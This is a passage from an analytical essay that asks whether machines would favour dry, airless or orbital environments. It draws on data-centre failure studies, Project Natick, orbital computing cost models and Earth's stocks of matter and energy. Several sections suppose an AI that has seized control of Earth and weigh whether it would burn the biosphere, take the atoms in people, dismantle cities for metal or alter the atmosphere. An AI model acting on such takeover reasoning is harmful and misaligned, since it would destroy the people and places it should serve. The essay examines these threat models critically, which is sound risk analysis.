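Manousakis and colleagues then extended the Arrhenius formula to include humidity. For faults in the exposed parts, they multiplied the heat factor by exp[b(RHe − RHb)], where RHb is the normal relative humidity and RHe is the raised one, both in per cent. They took b as 0.0455 from earlier measurements of copper corrosion, so going from 30% to 60% humidity multiplies these faults by 3.9. After adjusting b to fit half of the disks in the humid data centre, they predicted a yearly failure rate of 3.04% for the other half, compared with an actual rate of 3.18%. Temperature accounted for only about 8% of the prediction.

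Warming humid air can therefore protect exposed electronics. Heating air from 25 to 35 °C without adding water lowers its relative humidity from 60% to about 34%. With the study's activation energy of 0.46 electronvolts, the heat multiplies corrosion faults by 1.8, but the lower humidity multiplies them by 0.3, so they fall by almost half. Mechanical faults still rise by the factor of 1.8. One of the cool data centres got this benefit from its server layout. Its disks sat behind the processors, whose waste heat warmed the incoming air from about 20 to 42 °C and lowered its humidity from 44% to 13%. A server can thus lower the humidity around its weakest parts without anyone having to dry the air outside.

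Outside air was also by far the cheapest way to cool. Its equipment cost $0.70 per watt of computing, compared with $2.50 for chillers, and it used about an eighth of the electricity. For a 300-watt server with four disks in the worst of the humid data centres, the extra disk failures cost about $16 a year at $100 a disk. Dropping the chillers saves about $107 a year at the study's electricity price, plus $540 in equipment at the start. The equipment prices come from a 2007 vendor paper and are surely out of date, but they would have to be very wrong for chillers to be cheaper overall.

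The answer could change with the price of the hardware. An AI processor costs tens of thousands of dollars, so an operator can justify much more protection for it than for a disk. But in the study, disks accounted for 89% of the hardware failures in an average data centre, and only 0.23% of processors failed in a year. Modern AI servers hold few or no spinning disks, so their failures may not follow the same pattern.

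Many companies have put data centres in places such as Arizona, parts of Spain and the Middle East partly because dry air lowers the risk of damage, according to an investigation by SourceMaterial and the Guardian cited in Scientific American. That fits Bardi's forecast that machines would concentrate in deserts, though people live in all three places and need the water there.

### Two years on the seabed

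If moist, oxygen-rich air is bad for servers, they should last longer without it. Microsoft tried this in Project Natick, though mainly to find out whether undersea data centres were practical. In June 2018 its engineers lowered a steel cylinder of servers, about the size of a shipping container, 36 metres to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. The cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen at atmospheric pressure, and nobody touched the servers until July 2020. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that they failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

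Press reports disagree about the numbers behind this comparison. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives six failures among 855 servers undersea and eight among 135 on land, over 25 months and eight days. BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* reports eight failures among the 855, and ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight among 864. The first set is almost certainly right. It gives failure rates of 0.70% and 5.93%, a ratio of 8.4, whereas eight undersea failures would give a little over six. Someone probably attributed the land group's eight failures to the undersea servers. The figure of 864 is Microsoft's count of the servers in the cylinder. The missing nine are unexplained, but too few to matter. Heise's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea* gives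 the right ratio, but both its percentages are ten times too small.

"Eight times" is a rough figure because it is based on only fourteen failures. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 24, so the undersea servers were very likely more reliable, but it is unclear by how much. The difference was also smaller than "eight times" suggests. About 2.8% of the servers failed per year on land and about 0.3% undersea, so the move prevented two or three failures per hundred servers each year.

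The experiment also doesn't show what helped. Microsoft mainly credited the nitrogen and the absence of people who might knock components. Microsoft's account of how engineers kept the cylinder connected also lists low humidity and cold, stable temperatures among the expected benefits. All of these changed together, so separating their effects would have taken more cylinders, for instance one filled with dry air instead of dry nitrogen.

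In the disk study, Manousakis and colleagues found strong evidence that humidity harmed disks, but no evidence that swings in temperature did. If the same holds for whole servers, dryness probably protected them more than steady temperature did, and removing the oxygen may have added little. That would weaken the argument from rust, because a machine that needs only dry air would have no reason to remove the oxygen people breathe.

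Microsoft did not go on to build undersea data centres. According to Microsoft, Ben Cutler, who led the project, said in 2020 that his economic model showed they would be considerably more economical than data centres on land. In 2024 Noelle Walsh, the head of the company's cloud operations, told Data Center Dynamics that she was not building them anywhere, although "it worked". Microsoft still uses what it learned to test other ideas, such as immersing servers in liquid.

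Servers in an underwater cylinder are hard to repair. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* quotes an industry specialist who says people already complain about servicing servers in tanks on land. Natick's engineers planned to switch off whatever failed, without repairing it, and replace everything after about five years. If the measured failure rates held steady for that long, a cylinder would lose under 2% of its servers, while an untended group on land would lose about one in seven. A five-year schedule suits a company less when it wants to install better processors sooner.

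Chinese firms have continued to put data centres underwater. One, Highlander, sank a 1,433-ton commercial data centre off Hainan in 2023. A larger one near Shanghai cost 1.6 billion yuan, has a capacity of 24 megawatts and should use 22.8% less power than a comparable site on land, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025). It opened in May 2026 and draws its power directly from offshore wind turbines, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). Its backers promote it for saving energy, fresh water and land, and longer-lasting servers seem to be a side benefit.

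### What AI servers tolerate now

Ordinary servers can tolerate a wide range of temperature and humidity. ASHRAE's 2011 guidelines, which the disk study used, allowed incoming air at 10 to 35 °C and 20 to 80% relative humidity. Later editions lowered the minimum humidity to 8%, and the most tolerant class of equipment may run in air at up to 45 °C. In 2021, however, ASHRAE added a class for densely packed, air-cooled machines, with a recommended range of only 18 to 22 °C.

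The limits of air as a coolant explain that narrow range more than the limits of silicon do. Air carries heat poorly, so a small chip that gives off a lot of heat needs cool, fast-moving air. Natick's racks drew 20 kilowatts each, while a rack of 72 Nvidia processors from the generation that went into wide use in 2025 draws about 120 kilowatts. At that density, operators pipe liquid through metal plates pressed against the chips, because water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms.

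Liquid cooling also lets computers run in hotter surroundings. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin systems, announced in January 2026, to accept cooling water at 45 °C. A simple radiator can cool water to that temperature even on a desert afternoon. People can't live for long in air at 45 °C, particularly if it is humid, so the temperatures that suit servers are already becoming less like those that suit people.

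Liquid cooling also makes the outside air matter less because the equipment needs much less air flowing over its boards, or none. A free-cooled server sits in a constant stream of outside air, with whatever dust and moisture the filters let through. Liquid coolant can corrode metal too, but operators control what is in it.

### Chip factories use air and water

Making chips requires much stricter conditions than running them. A particle smaller than a bacterium can ruin a circuit, so factories filter their air continuously and move silicon wafers between machines in closed pods, often filled with nitrogen. Workers wear suits that cover almost the whole body, mainly to protect the chips from skin flakes and hair. The machines that print the finest patterns work in a near-vacuum because air absorbs the extreme ultraviolet light they use. All these conditions are confined indoors, like the heat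 of a silicon furnace, and staff a few metres away breathe ordinary air.

A chip factory does need ingredients from outdoors, including water. Machines rinse the wafers repeatedly between manufacturing steps, using water stripped of nearly all salts, organic matter and dissolved gas. A large plant can use tens of millions of litres a day, though it can recycle much of that.

Many of the gases used to make chips come from the air. Suppliers cool air until it turns liquid, then separate its components by boiling point. Nitrogen, 78% of the air, keeps oxygen and moisture away from wafers and tools. Argon, just under 1%, fills the furnaces in which silicon crystals grow. Manufacturers react oxygen with silicon to form insulating layers, and the same reaction protects bare silicon from further corrosion. Neon makes up only about 18 parts per million of the air, but it is the main gas in many of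 the lasers that print circuit patterns.

So the water and air that some writers treat as a nuisance to machines are also raw materials for making them. This gives advanced AI a reason to use Earth, at least until it can make chips elsewhere. Nitrogen would be hard to get on an airless body such as the Moon. But needing water and air doesn't give the AI a reason to keep Earth fit for people. A factory can purify water that would poison a person, and it can use nitrogen from air that has no oxygen. Of the gases on the list, only oxygen depends on living things for its supply, and chipmaking needs so little of it that a factory could get enough by splitting water with electricity.

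### A sealed box or a changed atmosphere

An AI that wanted to keep its computers away from damp and oxygen could put them in nitrogen-filled containers or change the atmosphere, and the containers would take far less effort. Natick's cylinder was 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, so it held at most about 90 kilograms of nitrogen, or roughly 100 grams per server. A trillion servers packed the same way would need about 100 million tonnes, or one forty-millionth of the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

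Removing the oxygen from the air would be far harder than putting computers in sealed boxes. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning every living thing on Earth would use up around 0.1% of it, and turning all of it into rust would take over a million years of steel production at today's rate. Drying the air would be no easier. Evaporation replaces the atmosphere's water vapour about every nine days, so the AI would have to cover or freeze the oceans. An AI that expanded industry enormously might eventually manage either, but it would have had sealed boxes long before then.

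Hackaday's *Underwater Datacenter Proves To Be A Success* (2020) points out that anyone can seal racks in nitrogen anywhere, and gives cheaper cooling as the reason to choose the ocean. Operators on land have good reason not to fill whole buildings with nitrogen, because a technician who walked in would die within minutes. If robots did the repairs, that reason would no longer apply. People would then lose the breathable air inside data centres, which they could easily do without.

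Power lines, solar panels, mining machines and bridges stand outdoors and cannot easily be sealed off from the air. Common estimates put the cost of corrosion at around 3% of the world's economic output. That would be a real burden for a large machine economy, and it is the best remaining argument that machines would prefer different air. But paint, zinc coatings and corrosion-resistant alloys already prevent much of the damage, and building in a desert prevents more. Both cost far less than changing the atmosphere. Sealing also weakens the selection that substrate-needs convergence relies on, because sealed machines gain no advantage from a drier region.

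This removes a motive for changing the atmosphere deliberately, but it may make careless damage more likely. Sulphur and dust harm a server cooled by outside air, much as they harm people, so whoever runs it has some interest in clean air nearby. Sealing the server in a container ends that interest, because smoke from a neighbouring power plant would no longer shorten the server's life.

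## Tests and costs of computing in orbit

Orbit could well be a better place for machines than Earth, because it has stronger sunlight, no people, and a vacuum that keeps moisture and oxygen away from computers. Several companies now want to put data centres there. Tests suggest that today's chips would work well enough in orbit, but at present prices computing there would cost far more than on the ground.

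### Sunlight without neighbours

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces it. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, gets that light almost continuously, so it needs few batteries. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Google's Project Suncatcher, estimates that a solar panel there receives up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by the independent research group Forethought, compares orbit with good sites on the ground and finds a smaller advantage of three to five times. Bardi's ratio of at least seven for good desert sites therefore looks too high.

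Computing in orbit also avoids bad weather and local opposition. In many parts of the United States, a new data centre can wait up to five years for a grid connection. By mid-2025, local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth more than $98 billion, according to an industry tracker that Forethought cites. But these obstacles come from people. An AI that had already gained control of Earth would not need planning permission, so building on the ground would be more attractive to it than it is to a company today.

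People could still attack machines in orbit. Forethought concludes that an orbital data centre would be easier to destroy than one on the ground, because anyone can track it and several countries have missiles that can hit satellites, but that its data would be much harder to steal.

### Losing heat in a vacuum

In SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the American communications regulator, the company names "radiative cooling" as an attraction of orbit. This does save water, but a vacuum is also what keeps coffee hot in a flask. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose it only by giving off infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the most that a surface can radiate:

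q = σT⁴

Here q is the power in watts per square metre, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 K, or 27 °C, q is about 460 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square metre of panel emits about 920 watts. One megawatt of computing therefore needs roughly 1,100 square metres of ideal radiator, about the area of four tennis courts.

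Real radiators shed less heat than the ideal panel because they radiate slightly less, the rest of the spacecraft blocks part of their view, and they absorb some sunlight and some infrared from Earth. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, accounts for these effects and estimates that one megawatt of computing needs 2,500 m² of radiating surface. This is only a little more than the combined area of the ideal panel's two faces, because Turyshev's radiators run hotter than 300 K.

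The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so warming it from 300 to 350 K lets it shed 85% more. But the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it. Forethought notes that modern chips automatically slow down at around 83 to 85 °C, which limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60 °C.

The radiator's weight is a bigger difficulty than its size, since the solar panels for the same megawatt cover more than twice the area. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a megawatt would need 77 tonnes. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could reach about 175 watts per kilogram, which would bring the weight below 6 tonnes and make cooling a few per cent of the total cost. Nobody has flown such light radiators on the necessary scale. Turyshev's assumptions imply between 5 and 25 tonnes, so Forethought's figure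 is near the optimistic end.

Another design has no separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips and cooling surfaces across the whole solar array, in panels of 1 to 4 m². A flat black plate that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C. If the plate turns some of the sunlight into electricity and chips on the plate turn that electricity back into heat, the average temperature stays the same because the total energy doesn't change. An array is therefore large enough to cool whatever it powers, provided that its builders can spread the heat evenly from small, hot chips.

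### A chip in a proton beam

Chips in orbit lack the atmosphere's protection from radiation. Fast particles gradually degrade a chip's insulating layers, and a single particle can flip a stored bit or crash a processor. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured both effects on Trillium, one of Google's AI processors, by exposing it to a beam of 67 MeV protons at a cyclotron in Davis, California.

The expected dose for a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium was about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. A rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram, and a person who receives 400 to 500 rad at once has about an even chance of dying without treatment. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the expected five-year dose. One chip received 15,000 rad, the highest dose in the test, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure.

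Bit flips are a bigger problem. The memory had an error that it could detect but not correct about once every 50 rad, or three times a year at the expected dose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put this at about one failure per ten million inferences (uses of a trained model to produce an answer), which is probably acceptable. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per processor per year, at least thirty times lower than the beam test implies, so it is probably somewhat too optimistic on this point.

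Errors are a bigger problem when training a model, because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks. At three errors per chip per year, a cluster of 16,384 processors would have one about every eleven minutes. Meta ran a cluster of that size on the ground and had a hardware failure about every three hours. Most memory errors in orbit would only require the software to restart from a saved copy, but the Google team also recorded some wrong data that the memory didn't flag.

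The beam contained only protons, not the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, which are rarer but do more damage when they hit. The test was also too short to reproduce five years of wear. Google plans to get better evidence from two prototype satellites, which it aims to launch with the satellite company Planet by early 2027 (Beals 2025, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*).

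Training also requires chips to exchange data quickly. Commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, while Google wants about 10,000. To reach that rate, it proposes flying the satellites close together. One example design places 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central point, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. In the laboratory, a single pair of transceivers carried 800 gigabits per second each way. Forethought expects orbital data centres to begin with inference, where each satellite can answer requests by itself.

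### Nobody to replace a part

Technicians replace failed processors on the ground but not in orbit, where the solar panels and radiators that served a failed chip go to waste. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre would lose 9% of its computing power each year, which compounds to 38% over five years. To make up for this, it adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

The 9% comes from Meta's cluster, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all 419 would give about 17% a year, so the figure presumably leaves out faults in cables, power supplies and other parts. It also describes hardware running in ordinary air. Microsoft's undersea servers, sealed in dry nitrogen, failed at only about 0.3% a year, and a vacuum is at least as dry. Those were ordinary servers, though, and AI processors run hotter. Too few AI chips have flown to show whether the failure rate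 in orbit would be well below 9% or, because of radiation, above it.

Advanced AI might not have this problem for long, because robots that could repair satellites would remove most of the penalty.

### How cheap launch would have to be

Google's best-known claim is that energy for computing could cost roughly the same in orbit as on the ground if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues based this on SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which weigh 575 kg, carry solar panels that produce an estimated 28 kilowatts, and last about five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching one would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of service. Electricity for American data centres costs between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year. At $3,600 per kilogram, the Falcon 9 price that the team used, the launch would cost $14,700 per kilowatt per year.

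This calculation compares a launch bill with an electricity bill. It leaves out the chips and the buildings, which is reasonable for a comparison of power. But it also leaves out repairs, ground stations and the cost of making the satellite, and a company that buys electricity has no expense to match that last one. Beals's summary refers to the cost of "launching and operating" a data centre, which is more than the calculation covers. The Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kg per kilowatt, whereas Turyshev expects 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt for a satellite full of computers. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the launch bill doubles to $1,600.

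The forecast price is also uncertain because it assumes that the price of launch will fall by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. It fell at that rate between SpaceX's first rocket and its Falcon Heavy, over about 400 tonnes of cargo. Reaching $200 per kilogram would take another 370,000 tonnes, or about 180 flights a year of Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX is developing. But in 2025 SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites weighing 575 kg each, more than 1,400 tonnes in total, and launch still costs about $1,500 per kilogram, not far below the $1,800 it had reached by the end of the earlier decline. Cheap launch seems to depend more on whether Starship works than on accumulated launch experience.

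Forethought tried to estimate the total cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware in every case.

| Where the computers are | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, with its own power and full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
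| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion |

Computing in orbit would cost about the same as computing on the ground if launch prices fell to around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of today's price. Forethought estimates that SpaceX's own costs would fall to that level if it could fly both stages of Starship about ten times each. As of May 2026, it had reflown a booster but never an upper stage. Customers would also have to pay SpaceX's profit, so SpaceX could break even on computing in orbit earlier than Google or a start-up that buys launches from it.

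The table also shows that moving a data centre from the grid to orbit saves only about a fifth of the cost, even at a launch price of $50 per kilogram, because most of the money goes on computing hardware that costs the same anywhere. That saving may be enough to determine where a company builds, but it wouldn't make Earth worthless to a machine.

Other studies are mostly less favourable to orbit. The consultancy BCG (2026) finds that orbital data centres would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground today, and considers them unlikely to compete on cost even after realistic improvements. But BCG expects launch prices to fall to perhaps $100 per kilogram, the same price at which Forethought finds parity. BCG estimates that launching a gigawatt of capacity would cost about $30 billion at today's prices, which implies only $2 billion at $100 per kilogram. The two must therefore disagree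 mainly about the cost of building and replacing satellites. An analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, quoted by SatNews (2026), puts the threshold for parity at about $300 per kilogram.

Turyshev puts the cost of a ground data centre's power supply, cooling and buildings at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. A satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt can match that only if building and launching it cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, not counting communications or failures. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Turyshev thinks orbital computing makes more sense at first for data that already come from space, such as satellite images, because processing them in orbit reduces how much has to be sent down.

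### What companies have launched and planned

Little computing hardware is in orbit so far. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60 kg satellite in 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a processor common in data centres on the ground. A Chinese project called the Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on them, according to Forethought. Starcloud has since raised $250 million, but Dina (2026) points out in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that the company may struggle to book launches after SpaceX retires Falcon 9 in 2028.

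The plans are much larger. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites, a system it now calls Starmind. SpaceX described it as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power, according to a public notice from the regulator, FCC (2026). The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

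Days later Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for these satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). It fits 72 AI processors into about a third of the usual space, and Nvidia and SpaceX plan to launch it in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). If it draws as much power as Nvidia's earlier 72-processor racks, it will need about 300 m² of radiating surface by Turyshev's ratio. Google has ordered a launch for Suncatcher satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

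None of this shows that computing in orbit will work as a business. SpaceX has warned investors that its plans for it are unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

### Crowding and debris

In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) predicts a pilot fleet at most. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which estimate that computing costs about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much in orbit as on the ground. (Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence.) SpaceX eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says will take thousands of launches annually. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and Starship has reached orbit twice. At 150 tonnes a flight and 40 kg per kilowatt, 145 launches would add about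 half a gigawatt.

Debris is a separate problem. Below about 600 km, thin air drags most dead satellites down within a decade or two, but at 1,000 km they can stay up for centuries. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the lower region. Four of Starmind's six altitude bands still need an approved plan, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). Canales says SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites in the higher region.

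Forethought considers debris a modest risk to any one satellite, since SpaceX has reported no confirmed losses to it in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink flight. But large radiators are bigger targets. Turyshev calculates that a radiator's chance of avoiding any puncture falls exponentially with area and time, so designers would have to divide the cooling system into sections that can fail separately. Each Starlink satellite already makes 35 to 40 avoidance manoeuvres a year. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one every second. A bad enough series of collisions could set off a chain reaction, known as Kessler syndrome, that would make some orbits unusable.

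Machines would have reasons to prevent that, because they would lose their own satellites. They would have less reason to care about effects on the atmosphere below. If a million satellites each lasted five years before burning up in the atmosphere, about 550 would burn up every day. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, asked for a review of what re-entries on this scale would do to the air. The FCC replied that environmental effects were outside its jurisdiction, Smith reports. Moving computers to low orbit would therefore not entirely remove them from people's surroundings.

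### When computing could move

Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks it could take much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. In its fast scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable by 2027, and up to 100 gigawatts of computing are running in orbit by the end of 2030. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches the first substantial batch, about 4 gigawatts, in 2031. Starship's progress up to December 2026 fits the slow scenario better.

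These forecasts exclude AI that transforms the economy. Advanced AI could build rockets faster and would not care whether investors made a profit, so it might move computing into orbit sooner. But it would still depend on Earth at first. Every chip, solar panel and radiator now in orbit came from a factory on Earth, and a Starship needs about 4,500 tonnes of propellant to lift 150 tonnes of cargo. Forethought expects that by the time launches are cheap and frequent, the supply of chips may limit orbital computing. Moving computers off the planet would free some land, power and cooling water, but the mines and chip plants would stay on Earth and have to produce more. If satellites still lasted about five years, Earth's factories would have to replace all the machines in orbit every five years until there were factories elsewhere.

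## How much matter and energy Earth, its crust and the Solar System hold

Factories in space would have plenty of raw material, because Earth holds only a tiny part of the Solar System's matter. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told an AI conference in 2017 that AIs will notice what people noticed long ago, "that most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere". In the same speech, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted that an AI civilisation would start spreading into space this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

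Schmidhuber is right about where most of the resources are. But an AI deciding what to use first would also have to consider how concentrated they are, how much energy it takes to reach them, and where to put its waste heat. Earth's resources are relatively concentrated and take relatively little energy to reach, but Earth is a bad place to get rid of waste heat.

### Matter

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that living things contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon, including 450 billion in plants and 0.06 billion in people. Doubling these figures gives roughly the dry mass, which leaves out water. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) found in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* that the mass of buildings, roads, machines and other objects still in use overtook the dry mass of all life in about 2020, give or take six years.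 The table takes Mercury's mass from *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how to take the planet apart.

| | Mass in tonnes | Multiple of people's dry mass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's bodies, without water | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1 | Bar-On and colleagues |
| All living things, without water | 1.1 × 10¹² | 9,000 | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Human-made objects in use | 1.1 × 10¹² | 9,000 | Elhacham and colleagues |
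| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 20 billion | Standard estimate |
| Earth's crust | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 230 billion | Standard estimate |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 610 billion | Standard figure |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 trillion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Earth as a whole | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 50 trillion | Standard figure |

An AI that wanted matter would gain almost nothing from human bodies. People make more than their own weight in new objects every week, according to Elhacham and colleagues. All living people together contain about as much carbon as fossil fuels release in two days, and enough iron to supply the world's steel mills for less than ten minutes. All life on Earth weighs one twenty-five-millionth as much as the planet's crust.

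The planet beneath the biosphere, however, contains about half of all the rock and metal in the inner Solar System. Most of the rest is in Venus, under a crushing atmosphere at about 460 °C. The Sun and the giant planets are far heavier, but they consist mostly of hydrogen and helium. So an AI that wanted large amounts of rock and metal could have a use for Earth itself.

Earth's gravity makes that material hard to export. Sending a kilogram away for good takes about 63 megajoules from Earth, 9 from Mercury, 2.8 from the Moon and almost none from most asteroids (the energy per kilogram is half the square of the escape velocity). The gap is wider in practice because a rocket leaving Earth must also lift its own propellant, whereas an electric launcher could throw material off the airless Moon. Machines in space would therefore probably get most of their bulk material from the Moon, Mercury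 or the asteroids, and Earth's material would be most useful to machines on Earth.

### Sunlight and fuel

Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is the planet's radius. By the time the Sun's light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 8,500 times the power humanity uses.

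These figures can be used to test Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, repeats the line and argues that an indifferent AI could use the living world as fuel. Burning the dry mass of all humans, at about 25 megajoules per kilogram, would release 3 × 10¹⁸ joules, equal to 17 seconds of the sunlight reaching Earth. Burning all living things, at 19 megajoules per kilogram, the figure for dry wood, would release 2 × 10²² joules. That equals a day and a half of the sunlight reaching Earth, or about two and a half days of the portion that reaches the surface.

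Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it, though he warns that he has not done the calculation for years. This is close for land, where the ratio is between seven and eight. Living things on land contain about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release some 120 megajoules per square metre, while an average square metre of ground receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day. The ratio would be over thirty in a dense rainforest, but the oceans contain so little life that the average for the whole planet is below three.

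Living matter can be burned only once, though, while sunlight arrives every day. Soares accepts that the Sun provides far more energy but replies, as in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, that an AI could harvest both. Even a slight head start might let its probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the biosphere's energy "a rounding error" compared with what the AI would lose by slowing down to keep Earth habitable. The scale of the energy involved supports Christiano, since burning the entire biosphere would release only as much energy as an AI that had captured the Sun's whole output would collect in about 55 microseconds.

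*On Eating the Sun* argues that the Sun's mass is more valuable than its light. Matter contains an enormous amount of energy (E = mc²), and the physical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the energy it contains. The essay predicts that machines will convert at least half of the Sun into computers, fuel and supporting equipment within 10,000 years. If an AI could turn matter entirely into energy, the roughly 400 million tonnes of living human bodies, water included, would yield as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in about 6,700 years. The same mass of gravel would yield just as much, so the better an AI became at using any kind of matter, the less reason it would have to want the matter in people.

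### Why machines might start with Earth

The metal in cities is much more concentrated than the metal in rock, and somebody has already refined it.

| | Average crust | Typical ore | Electronic scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.006% | About 0.6% | 10–20% in circuit boards |
| Gold | About 0.003 grams per tonne | 1–5 grams per tonne | 200–350 grams per tonne in phones and circuit boards |

To get a kilogram of copper from typical ore, a mine has to dig up and crush about 170 kilograms of rock, whereas the copper in an old power cable is already almost pure. Recycling saves even more with metals that bind tightly to oxygen, such as aluminium, which takes about 5% as much energy to remelt as to make from ore.

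Most of what people have built is concrete and gravel, but metals make up a few per cent of it, or some 30 to 40 billion tonnes, nearly all iron and steel. A standard server contains about 15 kilograms of metal, so that would in principle be enough for more than two trillion servers. At 300 watts each, they would use over 30 times as much power as humanity does now. This count is an upper limit, because real machines would also need power plants and scarcer metals, but it suggests that an AI could expand a long way before it ran short of iron.

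Most of this metal is still in use in water pipes, railways, hospitals and power lines, and people would suffer if it disappeared. An AI could start with the unused metal in landfills. After that, taking metal from the planet's richest source would mean dismantling the places where people live.

Earth also has working power plants, ports and refineries, and the only chip industry. *On Eating the Sun* suggests that consuming Earth would probably provide more than enough computing power to work out how to consume the Sun. This is speculative, but starting with Earth makes sense, because an expanding industry gains most from what others have already built when it has little of its own. That advantage wouldn't last, because the crust contains about three million times as much copper as people have in use. Once machines could easily mine ordinary rock, cities would no longer matter much as a source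 of metal.

### The heat limit

Waste heat can leave Earth only as infrared radiation, and at present getting rid of the heat from sunlight takes up almost all of that capacity. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated what would happen if a civilisation kept adding more. Their result can be written as

T / T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^(1/4).

T₀ is the temperature without industrial heat and T is the temperature with it, both in kelvins. Q is the industrial heat per square metre of the planet's surface, and F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The formula has a fourth root because the heat Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

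If industry released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, Q/F would be 1 and Earth's absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19. The temperature at which Earth radiates to space would rise from 255 to 303 K. If the greenhouse effect stayed the same, the average surface temperature would rise from 15 to about 69 °C.

Waste heat is negligible today. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. But the gap would close quickly if waste heat kept doubling. The warming thresholds in the first three rows below come from their paper, and the multiples are calculated with the formula.

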